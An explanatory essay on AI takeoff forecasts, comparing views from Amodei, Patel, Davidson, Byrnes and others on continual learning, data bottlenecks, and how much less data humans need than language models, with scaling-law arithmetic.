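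Amodei's best example is programming. A new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and start work. Amodei said that users of Anthropic's programming tool rarely complain that the model lacks experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of past work. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes, and much of that isn't written down. Amodei thought a model could learn this by studying earlier edits, reading audience reactions and asking questions. He gave roughly even odds that AI would match an editor with six months' experience within one to three years.

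Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One idea is to make contexts longer, which he described as an engineering problem. Patel pointed out that context windows had grown little in about two years and that users report worse results with very long inputs. Amodei said results can get worse when developers train a model on short inputs and then let customers use long ones. If he is right, longer contexts would arrive as a series of product improvements, each a little more useful than the last.

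Amodei describes this as a "soft takeoff" along smooth but fairly steep exponential curves. He said performance on many reinforcement learning tasks rises log-linearly with training, so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. He also estimated that AI programming tools were speeding up the work by 15–20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. That estimate is hard to check, and Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the claim that current methods are sufficient.

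If existing methods are enough, a later breakthrough in learning would add less. But if the video editor's kind of learning turns out to be essential, we can't tell from smooth progress in everything else whether that ability will arrive gradually.

### When the argument would fail

Worse versions are most likely to come first when many groups are looking for the same thing. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that suddenly surpassed earlier Go programs. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, Christiano argues that Yudkowsky overestimates the size of that jump. In any case, computer Go was a small field, so one well-funded team could move far ahead of it. Language models are now a huge industry, but scenario A depends on the search for a new learning method. If Byrnes is right that the winning approach will look irrelevant until late, only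 a few groups may be working on it.

Secrecy also weakens the argument. A company could develop a method through five versions without publishing any of them. Outsiders would see a jump when it released the fifth, even though its own researchers had seen steady improvement. Greenblatt suspected in 2023 that AI companies were already using unpublished forms of autonomous learning, and Sutskever won't discuss his ideas about how people learn. Competitors can often work out what a rival has done, but that takes time.

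Partial versions must also be useful, but a new kind of learner would have to compete with language models that have had years of investment. Users would ignore it while it was worse, however fast it was improving. When it caught up, it would only roughly match the existing models, so there would be no jump at that moment. A jump could still follow if it kept improving quickly enough.

The argument for gradual improvement would fail most clearly for a method that achieves almost nothing below some threshold. Nuclear weapons are an example. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that even the least concentrated nuclear energy source holds about a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the most concentrated chemical one, with nothing in between. Engineers therefore couldn't reach nuclear explosives by gradually improving chemical ones.

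Yudkowsky uses the chain reaction itself as a comparison for AI systems that improve themselves. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000} \quad\text{or}\quad 1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000$$

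Learning from one's own discoveries could work similarly. If each discovery led to slightly less than one further discovery on average, the process would stall, and researchers might conclude that the method was worthless. A small improvement could then make it self-sustaining. The earlier, weak versions would have given nobody a reason to invest and given outsiders little warning.

Crossing a threshold isn't enough by itself to cause a sudden jump, though. A quantity growing 0.1% per round takes almost 700 rounds to double. Neutron generations take a tiny fraction of a second, but a round of training a large model can take weeks. For a sudden jump, the method would have to go well beyond the threshold almost immediately, or each round of learning would have to be very fast.

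## The case that efficient learning comes late

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how abruptly a better way of learning would arrive, but both treat it as a possible cause of a takeoff. Other forecasters agree that it would matter a great deal but expect it later. Some expect automated AI researchers to discover it. Others think efficient learning and general AI are both a long way off.

### Better data instead of better learning

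In a June 2026 essay on data for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that AI companies had been improving their models without doing much to improve how the models learn. He wrote that progress had come mainly from more and better training data, and from the computation used to produce it.

Patel counts reinforcement learning as part of this. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, and the successful ones are in effect new training data. But the method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies also pay experts for examples. He mentions job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

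As evidence, Patel cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but they can't copy the unpublished details of how it was built. He argues that catching up would be harder if those details were driving progress. But the short lag could have other causes, such as researchers changing employers.

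Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a published collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, six years of better data had the same effect as 12 times more computation, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more.

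That scale was only about one 60,000th of the computation used for Chinchilla. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many design improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. The test may therefore understate their benefits. Learning may also have improved since Patel's essay. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that OpenAI's prediction error on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That figure alone doesn't show whether the cause was better learning, better data or more computation.

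### Checking a task and repeating it

If progress depends on data, it should be fastest where companies can produce data cheaply. RLVR needs tasks that a program can check. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel adds that the model must be able to attempt the same task many times, cheaply and from the same starting point. He calls this requirement grindability.

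Programming meets both requirements. A company can make a thousand copies of an unfinished piece of software, have a thousand AI systems try to add the missing feature, and run tests to see which succeeded. Shopping on a website is just as easy to check, because the right item either arrives or doesn't. But Amazon would block a thousand bots that kept going through its checkout. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write it. Companies can build imitation websites for practice, and he expects rapid progress once models can build accurate ones themselves.

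Nobody can build a simulated election for a model to practice on. The result of a real one is easy to check, but it comes after months of campaigning, and nobody can rerun the campaign a thousand times with one speech changed to see whether it mattered. Patel says much the same about building a company or winning court cases. People learn these skills from a small number of messy experiences. A model that needs thousands of attempts never gets enough practice, so data efficiency may be the only way for it to learn them.

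AI companies hope that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks will become so good at learning within a session that it can also handle tasks nobody can repeat. Patel asks whether such a model, placed in the 1948 Texas Senate race, could give better advice than Lyndon Johnson, who won it. He calls this an open question but has doubts. Amodei had told him that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel reasons that if training doesn't carry over even from short inputs to long ones, it may not carry over from office work to founding a business.

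Even if the companies are right, he thinks the lessons would still have to go into the weights, because a model with millions of users can't keep everything it learns from them in its context. People likewise compress their working days into intuitions and general knowledge rather than remembering them word for word. But changing weights takes a lot of data. The programming tool Cursor has a model that learns from its users, but it learns only which suggested edits they accept. It does this with more than 400 million requests a day, far more data than one employee's week at one company provides.

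Patel therefore sees continual learning and data efficiency as closely connected. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, and that the developer would then transfer what it had learned into the weights if the user approved. Models would then improve mainly through use, and probably unevenly, since a model could learn from thousands of office projects in the time it takes to run one election campaign.

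### Automating research first

In his June essay, Patel wrote that the AI companies have a different plan, which is to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. Tom Davidson defends this order of events in detail in Forethought's paper on data bottlenecks.

Davidson starts from the point when a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as it would using only its human researchers. He expects the AI systems at that point to need far more data than people to learn a new skill, but to make up for this by being much faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. People could still do the parts of the research for which little data exists. A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin without an efficient learner and produce one along the way.

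He mentions several ways this could happen, including better training methods, much better in-context learning and practice on data that the AI systems generate themselves. He expects some combination of these to match or exceed human data efficiency, though he is unsure whether training from scratch will.

The new method would then have to work outside the data centre. Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Davidson and Byrnes both point out that human learning works far beyond the tasks it evolved for. Researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software, and on a few real-world jobs.

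Collecting data for the rest of the economy would then be fairly quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience per occupation, which would be enough for an efficient learner. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although he admits that some firms may refuse to share their data.

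### What kinds of data could run short

Davidson considers three kinds of shortage: quantity, quality and coverage.

A shortage of quantity means needing more of the same material, such as more encyclopaedia articles. He doesn't expect this to hold back an explosion, because better software means getting the same results from less data and computation, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

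A shortage of quality means that the existing training material teaches the right skill at too low a level. Companies can currently solve this by paying experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. But experts can't demonstrate work better than the best human work. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for a long time or by attempting problems that are easier to check than to solve. Davidson expects a one-time slowdown when progress reaches this point. Every later step would be harder than with human examples, but he sees no reason why the extra difficulty should keep growing.

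A shortage of coverage is a complete lack of material on a skill. For example, a company may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. Automated research would create this kind of shortage for itself, which Davidson calls the paradigm tax.

### The paradigm tax

Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems invented its successor, the only writing about the new design would be their own, and a model that needs a lot of data can't learn a subject deeply from a handful of papers. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on old methods and fall behind them on new ones. To prevent this, a company could have AI systems write a large and varied set of examples, or it could improve how its models learn. Either would take time and computation.

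Forethought argues that this tax would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In Davidson's example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, they would last 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

This depends on the tax being about the same size each time. Suppose that without a tax each step takes *q* times as long as the one before, and that the slowdown from the tax grows by a factor *g* at each step. Progress keeps accelerating only if

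$$q \times g < 1$$

In Davidson's example, *q* is 1/4, so the slowdown would have to quadruple at every step to cancel the acceleration. The table extends his example to a third step and shows each step's length in months.

| Slowdown from the tax | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always 1.5 times | 6 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 times, then doubling | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
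| 1.5 times, then quadrupling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 times, then growing sixfold | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |

The argument seems to hold with these numbers, but they are based on very strong acceleration. If the steps would take four and then three months without the tax, the slowdown would only have to grow from a factor of 1.5 to 2 for both to take six months. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an explosion happens only if the gains from better AI researchers outweigh the diminishing returns to research. A growing tax would make those returns diminish faster.

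The tax might grow because new methods build on each other. To understand the third new design, a model might first have to understand two others that people never wrote about. But the tax might shrink instead. Davidson expects companies to improve models until they can learn a new method from a few papers, at which point the tax disappears. He thinks AI systems will eventually take up new methods faster than people do, because thousands of copies can practise at once. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

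A rapidly growing tax could also reverse his order of events. If research stalled until models could learn new techniques from a few papers, efficient learning would have to come before most of the explosion. A commenter on the paper similarly objected that researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and have to keep updating it from limited experience as the field changes. They thought there was a good chance that a meaningful explosion is difficult or impossible before AI systems have roughly human data efficiency. In that case, efficient learning would set off the explosion, as Byrnes expects.

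The paper set aside a related problem. If new algorithms help mainly because training runs keep getting bigger, progress could be much slower once computation stops growing. Davidson thought this could plausibly prevent an explosion. In November 2026, he judged the effect to be small, but his estimate relies on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress.

### Whether a data centre has the right problems

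In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated researchers could produce a general superintelligence without sending AI systems out to work in the economy. He argues that for most valuable tasks, there is plenty of advice but no record of people doing them. Programmers left their code, but nobody has a comparable record of winning elections or negotiating with armed groups. Training on advice about these tasks is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

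This is also a problem for scenario A, since much human writing describes skills without demonstrating them. It is less of a problem for a system that can learn on the job, because the job supplies the data. Reed replies that nobody could perfect such a system without varied real problems to test it on. Researchers in a data centre would have to rely on benchmarks, and a learning method can get better at benchmarks without getting better at the work they are supposed to represent.

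Davidson's proposal to test methods across very different digital tasks partly answers this, but real-world data would still take time to collect. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed gives the example of the chipmaker TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he thinks developers would need months of recordings and would fail in their first attempt to use them. Such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about when these changes will come. But if Reed is right, AI would get better at most jobs only as fast as companies deployed it in them, which would look much more like gradual improvement than a sudden takeoff.

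Patel has moved towards Davidson's view. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would probably have said it was at least most of a decade away. He was impressed by how quickly models had improved at well-defined mathematical problems, and he thinks much of AI research is similar. Companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can find out by trying it.

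He added in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers can measure general learning ability too, for example by how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Searching for an efficient learner would then be a task that AI systems could check and repeat, at least with small models. He also said that the data improvements he and Han studied came mainly from better filtering and synthetic text, which don't require AI researchers to be experts in other fields. But that study covered only pretraining, while the experts in his June essay contribute to later stages of training.

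Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that models will soon be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large experiments, but he doesn't think this will make them "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, automated research could lead to a long series of better language models without producing a new kind of learner.

### Why the gap might mean general AI is far away

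Yarrow Bouchard, another critic of short AI timelines, draws a more pessimistic conclusion about AI progress from the same gap in learning. In late 2025, Bouchard put the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a system that acquires skills slowly doesn't have it, even if it has a huge number of them.

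Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. Some leading players have suggested that its win rate stopped rising because the best opponents played it repeatedly and learned to beat it, while AlphaStar had stopped learning. Bouchard thinks most jobs change in a similar way, and research more than almost any other. A system that can't adapt from little data therefore couldn't do AI research, and Davidson's explosion would never start.

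One part of this argument is now weaker. Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Patel's November essay describes hundreds of important mathematical results found by AI, including a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, so slow learners can evidently make discoveries. But mathematics is unusually easy to check and repeat, so these results don't show that models can keep up with a job that changes. Bouchard's probability is also hard to justify, because it implies almost no chance that somebody will find a better way of learning within seven years.

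Davidson and Bouchard therefore make opposite predictions about how AI systems will handle research methods newer than their training data. If the systems keep speeding up research while still learning inefficiently, a takeoff could begin without an efficient learner and produce one later. If they fall behind whenever the methods change, somebody will have to solve efficient learning before a takeoff can begin. Solving it could trigger the takeoff, as Byrnes expects, but the problem could also remain unsolved for decades.

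## How large the gap between human and machine learning is

All three positions accept that people learn from less data than language models do. The size and causes of the difference matter, because if extra senses or bigger brains account for it, there may be no new learning method to find.

### Counting words

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child receives. That adds up to 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organisers round up to 100 million. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes about 2,000 words an hour and calculates a total of 200 million by adulthood. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate of 350 million by college age.

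Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The table shows how many times more text that is than a human learns from, counting each word as one token.

| Human language input | Against 10 trillion tokens | Against 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words by age 12 | 100,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 200 million by adulthood | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |
| 350 million by college age | about 29,000 times | about 290,000 times |

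Since a token averages three quarters of a word, the true ratios are about a quarter lower. Patel describes the difference as close to a million-fold, the upper end of the range. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 821,000 years to hear the 9 trillion tokens used to train one small model with 3 billion weights.

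But these ratios compare learners that end up at different levels, so they don't measure data efficiency. A frontier model knows far more chemistry, law and foreign languages than any 12-year-old. A fairer test would give a model only as much language as a child gets and compare the two on the same skill.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind. Children process syntax like adults by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Models trained on up to 100 million words still do hardly better than chance at forming questions, such as turning "the dog that is barking is hungry" into "is the dog that is barking hungry?" But they learn much of the rest of their grammar from the first 10 million words, and increasing the training text to 100 million words helps less than one might expect. The gap between models and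 children therefore varies by skill and can't be described by a single ratio.

### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch things. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before age 12. Adding 20% for the second eye, which sees mostly the same things as the first, gives a total of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at four bits per token. By this estimate, a child's eyes send the brain 15 times as much information as the training set contains.

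The extra information also makes words easier to learn. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at one already knows about animals and stripes, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from other words.

The pseudonymous AI essayist Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that raw bit counts mean little because sensory input is extremely repetitive. Somebody sitting at a desk sees nearly the same picture every second. Gwern notes that image models can usually represent a picture in a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel puts all of a person's sensory input by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 10 to 100 billion, frontier models would still use 100 to 10,000 times more tokens than a person.

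Byrnes and Patel point out that people born blind, and deafblind people, reach normal general intelligence. Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain, so if the amount of data explained human learning, blindness should severely impair learning. Patel adds that deaf people who only sign and read receive far fewer than 200 million words.

This is good evidence that the quantity of sensory data is not the explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether a learner needs some experience of a physical world, since deafblind people can still touch things, move around and interact with others.

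### What a genome can carry

As Amodei argued, a language model starts from random weights, while a person is born with a brain that evolution has already organised. But the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, compares this with a fairly small language model of 8 billion weights, which needs about 12 gigabytes of memory. It adds that genes can't store any particular language, because they don't vary with the language people speak. Evolution therefore can't have passed down anything like a trained model's weights.

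A genome could still hold compact instructions for learning, such as how to wire the brain, how to change its connections and what to find rewarding. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued in an interview with Patel that the rewards were the more important discovery.

Curiosity is one reward that might take little space to encode. Agent57, a Google DeepMind program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark. The games included *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which points are so rare that earlier programs learned almost nothing. But the benchmark compares final scores rather than the amount of practice, so the result doesn't show that curiosity lets a machine learn from as little data as a person does.

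Evolution might also have found a better way to adjust the connections between neurons. Gwern replies that researchers have proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and none has beaten backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a neural network should change. This is evidence against the rules people have proposed, but the brain's own rule is still unknown.

If compact instructions do explain the gap, evolution is more an explanation of where an undiscovered learning method came from than an alternative to it. Such compact instructions would also fit Byrnes's view that intelligence has a fairly simple core.

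### What people already know

People also bring years of experience to a new task. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this helps by taking a simple platform game and removing the clues players normally rely on. In some versions, plain blocks replaced recognisable objects, or textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on. In another, the researchers rotated the game by 90 degrees, so that gravity seemed to pull sideways.

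Each change slowed people down. Hiding the main clues about objects all at once raised the time they needed to finish the game from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves. Most of the changes had little effect on an AI program playing a smaller version of the game, because it had never used those clues.

Familiar clues therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. Experience presumably helped them even more than this, since even in the hardest version they knew that objects persist and that pressing keys moves a character. In 2021, other researchers hand-coded general knowledge about objects, physics, agents and goals into a game-playing program, which then learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need.

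Comparing an experienced person to a network with random weights is unfair to the network, because only the person has prior knowledge. Trained language models also have prior knowledge, and they learn quickly in context, so prior experience explains a good deal about fast adaptation.

It doesn't explain why training remains so slow after a model has acquired that knowledge. Patel observes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, and might do a textbook problem only once or twice. A pretrained model has already read more than any person ever will, but it still needs hundreds of experts and far more attempts.

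Patel's evidence comes from what companies buy, and nobody has shown that they need all of it. They may collect thousands of examples because they want very reliable results for millions of users. Still, they spend billions of dollars a year on this material, so they have a strong reason to buy less if less would be enough.

### Whether size explains it

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel counts about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between brain cells) in the human brain, against roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. If a synapse does about as much as a weight, developers could close part of the gap just by building bigger models.

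The scaling law gives an estimate of how much. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer who makes a model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% less text. The larger size reduces the error from limited size, *A/N^α*, by about α%, while the missing text increases the error from limited text, *B/D^β*, by about β%. The best balance is where the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

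At that point, the error from size equals β/α times the error from text, so together they come to

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now let the model grow without limit. The error from size disappears, and the error from text can rise to fill its place without making the model worse overall. If D′ is the smaller amount of text the model now needs, then

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

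An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text according to the original unrounded constants, and about 7 times less according to the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues. Patel rounds the result to 10. With the corrected constants, a model 20 times larger, about the size of the brain by Patel's count, would need only about four times less text. Even the infinite model would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 7,000-fold.

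The saving can be larger for a model that starts well below the best size. Self-driving cars are a likely example. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights stored at four bits each. A human driver has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Tesla can't put a much larger network in those cars, so it has to compensate with more driving data. The car's hardware may therefore explain part of why it needs so much more driving data than a teenager learning to drive.

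If the formula holds, developers can't close the gap for language models by enlarging current designs and training them in the current way. But it may not hold so far beyond the tested range. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. These runs had the least text for their size, under 0.4 tokens per weight, and some had errors up to 70% higher than comparable runs. Including them lowers the calculated saving to about 6.4 times, so the formula still implies that size alone isn't enough. A brain that hears 200 million words has about two words per million synapses, a far lower ratio than any the researchers tested.

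The brain also may not follow the same curve, which describes only one kind of network and training. Gwern has objected that the formula gives only a loose lower limit on how data-efficient other networks and training methods could be, and researchers have already done better than it predicts with techniques such as training repeatedly on the same text. It is also unclear whether one synapse equals one weight. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one brain cell, although much of what they imitated may not matter for thinking.

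### A giant model on a child's reading

Gwern proposes that larger models could close the gap if developers also changed how they train them. Gwern suspects that memorising too easily stops a network from finding the general rule. A language model can memorise a page of text after one reading, while people forget nearly everything they read but often grasp the general point better.

Some small networks do eventually learn the rule. In experiments on what researchers call grokking, a network first memorises a set of arithmetic problems and gets almost every new one wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts solving new ones, because it has replaced its memorised answers with a method that works.

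Gwern proposes producing this change across many skills at once. A developer would build a model with more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, but train it on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. Training would alternate between large and small adjustments to the weights, which Gwern calls catapulting. The large adjustments would push the model out of solutions based on memorising, and the small ones would refine whatever it found next.

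This wouldn't necessarily take much computation. Training a model with 100 trillion weights for one pass over 100 million words would take about a seventh of the computation used to train Chinchilla, so a large company could run many passes. Holding the weights in memory and training the model stably would probably be harder.

Gwern rates the hypothesis, which remains untested, "unlikely" and says there is essentially no research on dense language models (those that use every weight to process every token) with more than 10 trillion weights. One critic replied that networks can generalise without memorising first, so a developer who penalises large weights properly might get the same benefit from a much smaller model. As a first test that needs little compute, Gwern suggests training small models both ways on arithmetic and seeing whether the catapulted ones improve faster on the hardest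 problems, even if they start out worse.

### Practising in imagination

Another way to learn from little experience is to practise mentally. An AI system can do this with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The system trains the world model on some real experience, then practises inside it.

DreamerV3, published by Hafner and colleagues in 2023, used this approach on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations, a task that takes thousands of decisions with very little reward along the way.

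Dreamer 4 (2025) went further and collected diamonds without playing the real game during training. It practised inside a *Minecraft* simulator trained on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and did much better than earlier systems that had imitated 100 times as much play. The simulator still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included records of which keys the players had pressed.

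EfficientZero V2 (2024) also plans ahead inside its world model and re-examines old experience as it improves. After the equivalent of about two hours of play per game, it averaged 2.43 times the human score across 26 Atari games. A few very high scores raise that average, but the median was still 1.29 times the human score.

The system beat people on 15 of the games and failed badly on some others. In *Private Eye*, where players must explore for a long time to find rare rewards, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. This fits what Dubey and colleagues found, because knowing what doors and keys are for helps most during exploration.

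These results show that machines can learn some tasks from a human-sized amount of real experience, without the undiscovered method that Byrnes expects. But *Minecraft* and Atari are small, closed worlds. Language models learn a lot about the wider world from text, but their usual training doesn't let them practise inside a separate model of that world. Companies have had little need for such a model so far, because running a real program is often cheaper and more accurate than using a model to predict the result.

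Byrnes also disputes whether imagined practice should count as data efficiency. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest inside its own world model, Byrnes would consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. A person who plays chess in their head isn't paying much attention to anything else, so imagined games replace real experience rather than adding to it.

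Byrnes's objection is strong when the purpose is to compare machines with brains. A child has only so many hours to imagine things, unless the brain unconsciously runs a huge number of fast simulations, which he finds implausible. But 40 million imagined games may be a good solution for a developer who has little data and plenty of computers. World models could therefore narrow the gap in data without explaining how people learn from so little practice, real or imagined.

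### What remains unexplained

Most of these explanations lack reliable estimates of their size, so nobody can multiply them together to work out how much of the gap remains unexplained. The clearest remaining difference is that people can learn a new skill from a few examples and keep it, while a trained model can usually do only one or the other.

Children's vocabulary offers a clue. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed the growing vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word rise with age *t* according to

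$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

If κ were 1, each hearing of a word would count equally, and the odds would double between 15 and 30 months. Frank estimated average values between 10.6 and 13.3 for the five groups of children. At 10.6, the odds grow about 1,550-fold over the same period, so a word with odds of 1 to 1,000 at 15 months becomes slightly more likely than not at 30 months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

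Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' values of κ clustered around 1. This matches the scaling law, in which every doubling of text removes the same share of the remaining error caused by limited text, about 22% with the corrected constants. For children, that share grew as they learned.

Children's brains mature, which improves their memory and the speed at which they process speech. Children also learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. Frank considers the order of what they hear a less likely cause, because parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and arranging a model's training text from simple to difficult doesn't help the model.

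His evidence is statistical and relies on parents' reports of which words their children say, so some of the acceleration may come from children becoming more talkative. He also tested only small models. Larger models do learn to learn, in that they become good at using examples in context, but typically after far more text than any child hears. We still don't know how children develop a similar ability from a few million words, or how they retain what they learn with it.

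## How much a more efficient learner could gain from existing text

Even if somebody closed the gap, a sudden jump would still depend on existing text containing a lot that current models have missed. The scaling law gives one estimate of how much they have missed, and experiments on learning more from a fixed set of text give another.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of public human writing are available for training, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts from the pages that search engines index. Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages, averaging about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives an initial figure of 510 trillion tokens.

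They then adjusted this for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model worse, which leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Training on the same text several times also helps somewhat, and they counted this as multiplying the stock by up to five. The 300 trillion therefore includes repeated text, and the amount of distinct good text is much smaller.

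Models have probably already been trained on much of the existing text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion in 2025. Most leading companies don't publish their figures. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and that the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, the largest would hold about 58 trillion in 2026. They projected that developers would use up the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval).

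The estimate dates from June 2024 and depends on training methods. In 2022 the same team counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to run out by 2024. They raised the figure after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and papers, and that models can benefit from training on the same text more than once. A better learner might raise it again by learning from text that developers now discard. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, contains 3,100 trillion tokens. But the scaling law implies that each additional token helps less than the one before.

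### What is left in 15 trillion tokens

In the scaling law, the error from limited text is *B/D^β*. The table shows its size for three amounts of text, using both the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and the unrounded constants from 2022.

| Training text | Error from limited text, corrected constants | Error from limited text, 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.073 | 0.139 |
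| 15 trillion tokens | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 0.011 | 0.031 |

At 15 trillion tokens, the corrected constants leave an error of 0.032. Removing all of it would be like raising the probability of the right token from 50% to 51.6%. (The rounded exponent printed in 2022 gives 0.08 instead of 0.072 for the other fit.)

The last tenfold increase in text, from 1.5 to 15 trillion tokens, removed a similar amount:

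$$\frac{B}{(D/10)^{\beta}}-\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}=\left(10^{\beta}-1\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

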